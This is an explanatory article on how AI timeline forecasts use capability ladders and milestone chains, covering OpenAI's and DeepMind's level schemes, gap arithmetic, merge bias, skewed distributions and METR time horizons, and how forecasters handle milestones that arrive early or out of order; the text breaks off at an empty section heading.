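# Skipped and reordered capability milestones in AI timeline forecasts

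## Capability ladders and the forecasts built on them

A capability ladder is a ranked list of AI capability levels or milestones, running from what systems already do to what nobody has built. Each entry is a rung, and the time between reaching one rung and the next is a gap. Companies use ladders to describe their own progress. Forecasters use them to estimate when very advanced AI will arrive, and for that purpose the order of the rungs matters as much as their content. If AI can reach the fourth rung only after the third, evidence about when it will reach the third also helps predict when it will reach the fourth.

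OpenAI showed its staff a ladder of five levels in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024). Google DeepMind already had one, called "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out in *Position* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is loosely an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The table takes OpenAI's wording from Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024).

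| Level | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots: conversational language | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Reasoners: human-level problem-solving | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Agents: systems that can take actions | Expert: at least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Innovators: AI that can aid in invention | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile |
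| 5 | Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization | Superhuman: better than every human |

The rows of the two ladders do not line up, and the ladders are ordered on different grounds. The order of DeepMind's levels follows from their definitions. A general system earns a level only by performing at that standard on most cognitive tasks, so any system at the Expert level has also passed the Competent level. Individual skills can reach a higher level first without changing this order. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but rated it Emerging overall because most of its skills were still at that level. They put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, in a separate column for narrow systems.

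OpenAI's levels describe different kinds of ability, and the definition of an innovator (level 4) doesn't require it to be an agent (level 3) first. A system that helped chemists invent compounds only by answering their questions would reach level 4 without reaching level 3. The order of the levels is a prediction about how AI research will go, and it could be wrong.

### Why forecasters use rungs

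The obvious alternative is to forecast one date for AGI. The trouble is that the answer swings with the wording. A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the point when machines could fully automate every occupation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites that spread of 69 years as a reason to distrust expert polls. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly dropped the term AGI and dates more precise milestones. Three of them recur throughout this subject:

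- An automated coder (AC) is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human AI researchers and so makes them unnecessary.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

The group's test for the last of these, TED-AI, is whether the system could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

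Rungs also let a forecaster find out early whether progress is ahead of or behind the forecast, because the lower rungs are expected sooner. Morris and colleagues had a similar use in mind when they modeled their levels on the standard scale for self-driving cars, which gave engineers and regulators a shared way to talk about partial progress.

Capability ladders can still be vague, though. In the Axios article *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) pointed out that AGI, OpenAI's goal, does not appear on the company's five-level list. Goldman suspected that the companies were replacing one vague term with others, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to define as AGI. People who disagree about whether AI has reached a vague level will also disagree about whether the levels were reached in order.

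### Extrapolating and chaining

Some forecasters predict when AI will reach higher rungs by extrapolating from when it reached lower ones. If AI had reached one rung in 2020, the next in 2022 and a third in 2024, they would date the fourth to 2026. In practice the rungs are often points on a continuous measure. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In 2025, the AI Futures Project started its forecast by extending METR's trend line and guessing which time horizon would amount to an automated coder. The resulting date depends on both the slope of the line and the guess.

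Many forecasters plot capability against effective compute rather than time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes effective compute as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software, so a method that reaches the same capability with half the computation doubles effective compute. The quantity is undefined until someone chooses how to measure "same capability". AI Futures Project forecasters wrote in August 2026 that treating training computation as one number that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught".

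Other forecasters chain milestones. They date the first one and add an estimate for each gap above it:

date of the top rung = date of the first rung + first gap + second gap + …

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), whose supporting forecast ran from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortened that time to allow for help from the AI already built. To use invented numbers, if humans alone would need six years, and AI help made AI software improve three times as fast throughout, the gap would last two years.

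Chaining lets a forecaster date rungs far above anything in the record, but the estimates depend heavily on judgment because nobody has observed the gaps between those rungs. Many forecasts mix the methods. The AI Futures Project's newer model, for example, extrapolates as far as the automated coder and then estimates how quickly the later milestones follow.

### Reading a forecast

Forecasters usually give a range of dates for a milestone rather than a single one. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085 for the automated coder. This means he thought the milestone had a one in ten chance of arriving before mid-2027, an even chance of arriving by mid-2032, and a one in ten chance of arriving after 2085 or never. The 80% interval between the outer dates is very lopsided, extending five years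 before the median and more than fifty after it. This shape is typical because a milestone can be delayed for decades but cannot arrive before the forecast is made.

In a lopsided forecast, the median also differs from the most likely year, and confusing the two has caused misunderstanding. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published it, while their medians were somewhat later.

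Forecasters can also express the same beliefs as cumulative probabilities, the chance of arrival by a given date. In the August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, so his median fell before 2030. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's newest forecast, gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. This range of probabilities for a single date is easy to misread as a range of dates.

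Most of these numbers begin in a simulation. The forecaster assigns a range of values to every input that is uncertain, such as how fast computing power will grow or how much AI speeds up research. A computer draws one value for each, works through the arithmetic to a date, and repeats this many times. Each run is one possible future. Sorted by date, the runs give the forecast directly: half of them reach the rung by the median, and a tenth by the 10th percentile. (Forecasters call this a Monte Carlo simulation.)

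The input ranges largely determine the spread of a forecast. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden assumed that AI software would improve 2 to 32 times faster once AI systems took over AI research. They treated each doubling within that range as equally likely, which puts the median at 8. Judgment also affects the final figures. Halstead's model gave 70% and nearly 90% for the two dates above, but he lowered both figures because they felt too confident.

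In his August forecast for TED-AI, Halstead limited the gap between the automated coder and TED-AI. Each simulation run already had a date for both. He drew a maximum gap for each run from four equally likely options (two years, five years, ten years or no limit) and moved TED-AI earlier if the gap exceeded that maximum. For example, if a run put the automated coder in 2029 and TED-AI in 2041, a five-year maximum moved TED-AI to 2034. He did this to account for the automation of chip research and production, which the model leaves out. In runs where the limit changed the TED-AI date, any error in the automated coder's date carries over to it.

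### When the order fails

An out-of-order arrival happens when a later rung, or a skill assigned to it, appears before an earlier rung is complete. It can happen in three ways, all of which occur in young children. Parents expect a child to crawl, then stand, then walk. Some children never crawl, so they skip a rung. Some stand before they crawl, which swaps two rungs. Others shuffle along the sofa holding on with both hands while they are still poor at crawling, so part of walking comes early.

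Each event affects a forecast differently. A parent who expected walking three months after crawling has no starting date to count from if the child skips crawling. If the child stands before crawling, the gap between crawling and standing is negative, which no one had allowed for. The shuffle along the sofa is the hardest to interpret because the child may be developing fast in general or may just have strong legs.

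Skips are hardest to confirm in AI because outsiders see only what companies announce. Goldman thought OpenAI might keep its progress quiet and then appear to "leapfrog a level or two". In that case, it would have reached the levels in between privately. A true skip requires that the level was never needed. In *The Order We Assumed*, Zinner (2026) reexamined a forecast his newsletter had made that February and asked how much of its sequence was necessary and how much copied the way people do research now. He gives an example from mathematics in which two steps swapped order. Mathematicians normally read and referee a written proof before they accept it, and a computer-checked version comes later, if at all. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. It came as about 17 million lines of machine-checkable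 code, with the conventional written proof still to follow.

The clearest AI case of part of a milestone arriving early underlies the newest forecast. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speedup attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by that month below 4%. A superhuman AI researcher is important in large part because it would strongly accelerate research, and a good deal of that acceleration had arrived while the forecasters still expected the milestone in the following year.

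The way milestones are defined limits which of them can be skipped or reordered. The AI Futures Project requires a superhuman AI researcher to qualify as an automated coder as well, so the researcher milestone cannot come before the coder milestone, whatever AI turns out to be good at. A system with excellent research taste (skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results) but mediocre coding would not count as a superhuman AI researcher. Part of the later milestone would have arrived early, and a forecaster who watched only for completed milestones would miss it.

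When milestones arrive out of order, a forecaster can move the date, widen the range or redraw the ladder. Forecasters have done all three, for various reasons. Lifland and colleagues moved the date. After METR's estimate, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, whereas earlier the most bullish among them had given even odds of one before 2029. Before that, in December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo had widened the range. He kept his model's median but raised the chances of both very early and very late arrival, mainly because he doubted the model and the trend it was based on.

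Google DeepMind has gone furthest in redrawing the capability ladder. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a system separately on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing each score with a broad sample of adults. They propose this because AI capabilities are jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and weak on neighboring ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that this unevenness is too great for any single metric to capture well. A profile of separate scores doesn't assume that capabilities arrive in a particular order, so a system can't violate that order. But forecasters then have no gaps between milestones to add up, and to get a date they must still pick a threshold, such as beating the median adult on all ten faculties.

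Which of these responses is right depends on why the milestone arrived early. If progress is faster across the board, every rung above it should come sooner, but if the cause is peculiar to one skill, the rest of the ladder may be as far away as before. The second case can be mistaken for the first. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) says that AI systems use their strengths to compensate for severe weaknesses, and that an observer who takes the result for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

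## How a fixed order enters the arithmetic of a forecast

A superhuman coder is AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies. A forecaster might place it before a superhuman AI researcher for any of three reasons. The researcher's job may include the coder's by definition. The coder may help people build the researcher. Or the forecaster may simply be used to that order, because human researchers usually learn to run experiments before anyone trusts them to choose which ones to run. If a superhuman researcher arrived with no superhuman coder before it, how to interpret that would depend on which reason the forecaster had.

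### Containment, causation and custom

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of *AI 2027* that dates the steps after the superhuman coder, defines its milestones so that any superhuman AI researcher is also a superhuman coder. If a company announced a superhuman AI researcher tomorrow and nobody had seen a superhuman coder, either both milestones would have arrived on the same day, with a gap of zero, or the announcement was wrong and the system couldn't code well enough to qualify. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher or very close to one, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will turn out to be hard.

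In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) also built containment into the steps below the superhuman coder, so each milestone keeps all the earlier requirements. At one milestone the AI handles large codebases. At the next it does so without unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) and from only a vague description of the goal. Further milestones add several interacting projects, then specialized company work, then low cost and high speed. An AI that learned to work without unit tests and from vague instructions before it could handle a large codebase would pass neither of the first two milestones at first, then both at once when it could handle the codebase.

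Causation fixes the order of milestones more loosely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the causal link that most AI forecasts rely on, in which AI systems add to the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. Forecasters express the effect of AI help as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with that help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the multiplier at 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman researcher.

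A link like this affects how soon the next milestone arrives, but it doesn't make the earlier one necessary. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland's model starts from the time humans alone would need, which assumes that people could reach the next milestone without the earlier one. If a milestone seems to have been skipped, then either the next one needed less help than forecasters thought or the help came from another source, which could be an AI coder that fell short of the skipped milestone. Such help grows gradually, even before a milestone is reached. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

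Some causal links could be stricter. If companies could train the later system only on data that the earlier one had produced, the earlier milestone would have to come first. An apparent skip would then suggest that some company had reached it in private.

Custom is the weakest reason for an order and probably the easiest to mistake for one of the others. Much of it comes from watching children. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sorted 14 kinds of mental ability into three layers, and distinguished between which abilities children develop earlier and which abilities depend on others. Following a long conversation, for example, depends on memory, because the listener has to remember what was said at the start. When the two criteria conflicted, they gave more weight to dependence. They also note that child development has no single invariable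 sequence, and that their method doesn't test whether the proposed dependencies are real.

AI systems have already acquired abilities in a different order from children. According to *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to human performance at understanding other people's intentions, which children typically manage no earlier than age six or seven. Yet it failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which some children master at three. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models that handle both images and text. They wrote about 1,500 questions on 12 abilities, from knowing that a hidden object still exists to reasoning about machines. These models also did worse on the abilities that children acquire early than on later ones, and increasing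 model size improved the early abilities less, or not at all.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the later abilities depended on the early ones. If they did, models that were good at the early abilities should have been good at the later ones, but the study found no such correlation. After altering details of the pictures so that the correct answer changed, Li and colleagues concluded that the models had been relying on shortcuts. If so, the models had not skipped anything, because they had never truly acquired the later abilities. The missing correlation could also mean that the order is only a convention, at least for these models, and that a forecaster should drop it. But a forecaster who hears of a skip has to rule out shortcuts before changing the dates.

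### Adding up the gaps

The chain formula is easier to examine in symbols. Write T₁ for the date of the first rung, Tₙ for the date of the nth, and G₁, G₂ and so on for the gaps between neighboring rungs:

Tₙ = T₁ + G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ₋₁, where no gap is below zero

The assumption of a fixed order is entirely in the condition at the end of the formula. Without that condition, the formula would be true of any dates, since a rung that arrived before its predecessor would have a negative gap. In practice, forecasters impose the condition when they choose a distribution for each gap. Lifland and Jurkovic used lognormal distributions for nearly all of their gaps. A lognormal is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so its values are always positive and it has a long tail of large values. A forecaster who thinks two rungs might arrive together has to add that chance separately, as Kokotajlo and Lifland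 did with their 15%.

A limit on probabilities follows from the condition. Take any date. If the researcher never comes before the coder, then every possible future that has a researcher by that date also has a coder by that date. Some futures may have a coder and no researcher yet. So

chance of the researcher by a given date ≤ chance of the coder by the same date

The same holds for every pair of milestones in the sequence, so a later milestone can't have an earlier median. This is a useful check on published numbers. For example, anyone who accepts even the low end of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, and thinks that TED-AI would also have to be an automated coder, must accept at least a 35% chance of an automated coder by then.

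In a small example with invented numbers, a coder arrives in year 1, 2 or 3, with equal chances. A researcher follows either 1 or 3 years later, also with equal chances, regardless of when the coder came. There are then six equally likely futures, in which the researcher arrives in years 2, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 6. The mean is year 4, and the standard deviation, which measures how far dates typically fall from the mean, is 1.29 years. By year 2, a coder has arrived in four of the six futures, but a researcher has arrived in only one.

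The mean of year 4 is the coder's mean of 2 plus the mean gap of 2, and means always add this way. The standard deviation of the total also depends on whether long delays tend to occur together. Suppose the short gap always follows a coder that arrives in year 1, the long gap always follows one that arrives in year 3, and both gaps remain equally likely after one that arrives in year 2. Each gap is still as common as before and the mean is still year 4, but the standard deviation rises to 1.73. Lifland and Jurkovic make their gaps correlated to some extent, reasoning that if one skill proves hard to build, others probably will too. Treating the gaps as unrelated would have let long and short gaps offset each other too often, making the range too narrow.

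### A direct route to the later rung

Now add a 20% chance that someone finds a direct route and builds the researcher in year 2 without going through the coder. With two routes to the same milestone, the earliest date counts:

date of the researcher = the earlier of (date by the chain, date by the direct route)

In 80% of futures nothing changes and the mean is still 4, while in the other 20% the date is year 2, so the overall mean is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. The standard deviation rises to 1.40 because the direct route moves probability toward the early end of the range. The chance of a researcher by year 2 doubles from 1/6 to 1/3.

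| | Coder | Researcher by the chain | Chain plus 20% direct route | Chain with linked delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By year 1 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| By year 2 | 67% | 17% | 33% | 33% |
| By year 3 | 100% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| By year 4 | 100% | 67% | 73% | 50% |
| By year 5 | 100% | 83% | 87% | 67% |
| By year 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean date | 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 1.29 | 1.40 | 1.73 |

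The direct route changes the near-term numbers far more than the rest of the forecast. The median stays at year 4, and the chance of waiting until year 6 falls only from 17% to 13%. Someone who tracks only the median would not notice that the forecaster now believes in a shortcut.

A doubled chance by year 2 is not enough to identify a direct route, because linking the delays also doubles it while keeping the milestones in order. By year 4, however, the direct route has raised the chance to 73%, while linked delays have lowered it to 50%.

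A forecast that breaks the probability limit has no fixed order, but many forecasts that stay within the limit have none either. With the direct route in place, the researcher has a 33% chance of arriving by year 2 and the coder has a 67% chance, which is within the limit. But if the direct route is equally likely whatever the coder's date, there is a one in fifteen chance that the researcher arrives in year 2 and the coder only in year 3. The direct route would need more than a 60% chance before the researcher's probability for year 2 exceeded the coder's.

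The calculation so far treats the coder and the researcher as separate systems, linked at most by cause or custom. Under the containment definitions, the researcher from the direct route also counts as a coder, so a shortcut to a higher rung can bring forward the rungs below it. In those same futures, the coder's date moves from year 3 to year 2, the same year as the researcher's, and the coder's mean falls slightly, from 2 to 1.93.

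### A rung that needs every component

Some milestones require several skills at once, and for them the latest date counts:

date of the milestone = the latest of the dates of its components

Suppose a milestone needs two skills, and each independently arrives in year 2 or year 4 with equal probability. Both arrive in year 2 only a quarter of the time. Otherwise the milestone is reached in year 4, so its mean arrival is year 3.5, later than the mean of year 3 for either skill alone.

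Then one skill arrives in year 1. This is big news about that skill, which has come two years ahead of its mean. The pair still has to wait for the other one, and its mean falls only to 3. It would have fallen to 3 if the first skill had arrived in year 2 as well, because the second was never going to arrive sooner than that. The extra year of earliness is worth nothing to the pair. (A forecaster might take the early arrival as a sign that the second skill is coming sooner too, which is a question about how to revise a forecast after an observation.)

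Project managers know this effect as merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US government's audit office, works through a building project in which the plumbing and electrical tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and it falls to 22% with a third such test. If the project needed only one of the two to finish on time, the chance would be 84%. The same guidance mentions a Coast Guard ship whose key delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading into it. Even if each task independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all 57 would do so is only 56%.

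A milestone that needs several components arrives earlier on average when they share delays, because they tend to be late together rather than at different times. In the two-skill example, if both skills always arrived in the same year, the pair's mean would be 3 instead of 3.5. Links between delays can therefore change the mean of a milestone that needs every component, but not the mean of a sum.

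For nested milestones like those of Lifland and Jurkovic, it can be unclear whether to add the gaps or take the latest date. Lifland's middle estimates were three months of progress for large codebases and six for working without outside feedback. If the second effort can begin only when the first is finished, the two take nine months. If a company works on both from the start, and they take three and six months, it passes both milestones after six. Adding the gaps is right only if each one means the time left once the previous milestone is complete, and somebody estimating a skill in isolation could easily give the whole time instead.

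PERT, a standard technique for estimating project length, ignores merge bias, so its dates tend to be too early. *M-PERT* corrects this and also allows for alternative paths and for stages that end as soon as any one of several activities does. A realistic milestone forecast would probably need the same combination of operations: adding durations where one milestone must follow another, taking the latest date where a milestone needs several skills, and taking the earliest date where there is more than one route to a milestone.

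### Following the most likely next step

People often build a chain of milestones by asking what will most likely happen next, assuming it does, and asking again. This gives a date that is too early when the gaps between milestones are skewed to the right, meaning they can run over by much more than they can fall short. In the lognormal that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for the time humans alone would need to get from the coder milestone to the researcher milestone, the most likely value is a little over two years, the median about four, and the mean a little over five.

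Suppose a forecast has three gaps between milestones in a row, and each independently has a 60% chance of lasting 1 year and a 40% chance of lasting 4 years. Using the most likely length for each gap puts the final milestone in year 3. That is the most likely single sequence, but it has only a 22% chance because all three gaps must be short. There are three ways to have exactly one long gap, with a combined chance of 43%, so year 6 is the most likely date. Year 6 is also the median, and the mean is 6.6. Even a 20% chance of a direct route that reaches the final milestone in year 2 would lower the mean only to 5.7, still well after year 3.

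Adding the medians of the gaps is no better here, since each median is also 1 year. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen explain in *When 2 + 2 should be 5* that only averages can safely be summed, so the ends of ranges can't safely be summed either. In the example, the 90th percentile of each gap is 4 years. These add up to 12 years, but the 90th percentile of the total is 9, because three long gaps in a row are rare.

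Jørgensen, in *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, examined how far adding the most likely figures for each task underestimates the effort in software projects. In his example, ten tasks each most likely take 15 hours. A task can't take much less than 10 hours but sometimes takes 40 or 50, so the mean is 20. Adding the most likely figures gives 150 hours, but the work has a 99% chance of taking longer, and the total is most likely to be near 200. Of 44 software companies he surveyed, only two added means. In 42 real projects, the work took an average of 42% more effort than the most likely figure.

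One badly skewed item can cause most of the error in a sum of most likely values. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* prices a program of 32 unmanned aircraft at $2.47 billion by adding the most likely cost of each part. A simulation gives only about a 15% chance that this amount would be enough, and a median of $2.61 billion. Most of the parts have fairly even ranges, but software could come in about $3 million per aircraft below its most likely cost or $17 million above it. In a chain of AI milestones, most of the error may likewise come from a single gap that nobody knows how to bound.

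Simulation avoids the faulty addition because it adds the gaps within each run and takes the percentiles afterward. It can't correct errors in the ranges people enter. Jørgensen cites an earlier study in which software professionals gave ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of, and those ranges contained the true figure about 30% of the time.

The problem arose in the story of *AI 2027* as well as in its numbers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that listing the most likely thing at each point can be "degenerate". His example was a very strange event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will always leave it out, though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Leaving such events out makes a story's milestones come too early if the events are mostly wars and chip shortages,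 and too late if they are mostly breakthroughs. Lifland said the team had tried to avoid making the story too normal but probably should have included more surprises.

The scenario's overall date came instead from Kokotajlo's median, which was 2027 when the team began writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median had moved to 2028 by publication, but the team kept 2027, which was still his most likely year, partly because changing it would have been annoying. Several newspapers later compared that most likely year with dates that the group's newer model produced from median inputs, and reported a delay. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, the AI Futures Project objected that these were different kinds of date. Comparing Kokotajlo's most likely year with his median would have shown a one-year delay on the day the scenario came out.

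## Extrapolating from earlier rungs to later ones

Forecasters can try to extrapolate from the spacing of the earlier rungs in OpenAI's five levels, because the company's leaders have said when it reached some of them. In July 2024 they told staff that OpenAI was at level 1 (chatbots) and close to level 2 (reasoners). That September, when OpenAI released its o1 model, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had reached level 2. In January 2025 he presented Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, as the beginning of level 3.

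The gap between levels 2 and 3 was therefore about four months. Nobody announced level 1 when it arrived, but counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 makes the gap between levels 1 and 2 about 22 months. The average is 13 months, and two more gaps of that length would put level 5, AI that can do the work of an organization, in March 2027. A forecaster who relied on the latest gap instead would have predicted September 2025. Altman's dates mark the first product of each kind. Someone who waited for agents that were reliable at ordinary office work before counting level 3 as reached would have found a longer gap and made a later forecast.

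Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this type in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school child, and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler. He argued that another jump of the same size in the four years after GPT-4 could produce AI that does the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also based the forecast on growth in effective compute, which he estimated at between 30,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected roughly another 100,000-fold increase by the end of 2027, plus gains from giving models tools and more time to think.

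Those estimates support the claim that the inputs to AI would keep growing as they had. The claim about what capabilities those inputs would produce rests on the school grades, and nothing establishes how the gap between a high schooler and a researcher compares with the gap between a preschooler and a high schooler. The grades also averaged over very uneven skills. GPT-4 knew more law and medicine than any teenager but failed at things small children can do. Aschenbrenner's date may still turn out right or nearly right, given how much of Anthropic's research and development AI was already completing by August 2026. An accurate date would be decent evidence for his compute estimates and rather weaker evidence for the grades.

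### OpenAI's research targets

OpenAI has since given dates for two milestones that are not on its ladder. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

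On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first target, an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment.

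The definition leaves out how often the system has to succeed. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. In November OpenAI published a finer breakdown. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A system with that record can still complete some tasks that last days, so the September announcement could be true as worded. Someone who required 80% success without help could reasonably say the intern had not arrived.

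Reaching the first target on time also gives a forecaster little information about the second. The 18-month gap between the two dates comes from the original plan and was never measured. The intern works on tasks that somebody else has defined, while a researcher also has to decide what is worth doing. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't place the intern on the five-level ladder, where it could belong with the agents of level 3 or the innovators of level 4.

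### Ranks carry no distances

Suppose AI reaches levels 1, 2 and 3 in years 0, 2 and 3. The average gap between levels is 1.5 years, so two more gaps of that length would put level 5 at year 6.

Now suppose level 4 arrived at year 2.5, before level 3. By year 3 AI has reached four levels, with an average of one year between arrivals, so the same averaging puts level 5 at year 4. The forecast has moved by two years, although nobody has learned anything about level 5. The size of the move also depends on an arbitrary choice. If the forecaster instead averages the gaps in ladder order (2, 1 and −0.5 years) and counts from the date of level 4, the forecast for level 5 is year 3.3.

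The forecast also depends on how the ladder is divided into levels, even when actual progress is the same. Suppose OpenAI had split level 2 into school-level and graduate-level problem-solving, reached in years 1 and 2. The average gap between levels would fall from 1.5 years to 1, and the forecast for the top level would move from year 6 to year 5.

If AI reaches level 4 earlier than expected, that might well help predict when it will reach level 5. Perhaps companies scaled up training faster than anyone knew, and this will make the remaining levels arrive earlier too. But a forecaster can't infer this from the order of the levels alone. They need a scale on which both levels have positions, so they can measure how far AI has come and how far it has left to go.

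### Scales with distances

METR's time horizon is the scale that forecasters use most. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

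chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The point where the curve crosses 80% is the 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

Since b is positive, the chance of success falls as t grows, so the formula makes a ten-hour task harder than a one-hour task for every AI. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes would have an 86% chance of solving a half-hour task and a 12% chance of solving a 40-hour one. If it solves the long task and fails the short one, the fit treats both results, which had less than a 2% chance of occurring together, as prediction errors and adjusts the horizon a little. The fit cannot represent the two tasks having changed places for this model, so the reordering appears only as scatter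 around the curve.

Such scatter is large in practice. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a task's difficulty depended only on how long it takes people, the agent would have had mixed results on nearly every task in that range.

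The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks so that models can be compared even when they have taken different tests. It borrows a method from the scoring of school exams. Each model gets one capability score C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness s. Epoch AI chooses the numbers that best reproduce the published results under the rule

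predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model with a higher C should therefore do better on every benchmark, and models should pass the halfway mark on the benchmarks in order of D as they improve. If a new model is very good at mathematics but mediocre at reading charts, its C falls in between, and the differences between its actual and predicted scores are errors in the fit. The units are arbitrary, as with IQ. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, and a step from 130 to 140 may not be the same increase in ability as a step from 140 to 150. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November follow-up subtitled "The jagged frontier", includes an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of research output.

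Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) ranks the economy's cognitive tasks by how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do each one. In his model, higher spending, better chips and better algorithms raise effective compute each year, and a task becomes automatable once effective compute passes its requirement. Automating tasks in AI research then makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson gave even odds that AI would get from 20% of tasks to all of them in under three years.

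In this model too, an AI that can do a task can do every task earlier in the line. Suppose an AI trained with 10³⁰ units of effective compute can do a task that the forecaster expected to require 10³³. Either the task was easier than the forecaster thought, or the AI is more capable than expected for its effective compute. In the first case, only that task moves earlier in the line, whereas in the second, every remaining task is closer. The model is compatible with both explanations, so the forecaster needs outside evidence to choose between them.

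None of these scales fully settles how far apart the rungs are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR-style results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then climbed steadily for longer tasks. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. A forecaster who extrapolated the pace of progress from the flat stretch would have expected the later doublings too soon.

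### How wide the scatter is

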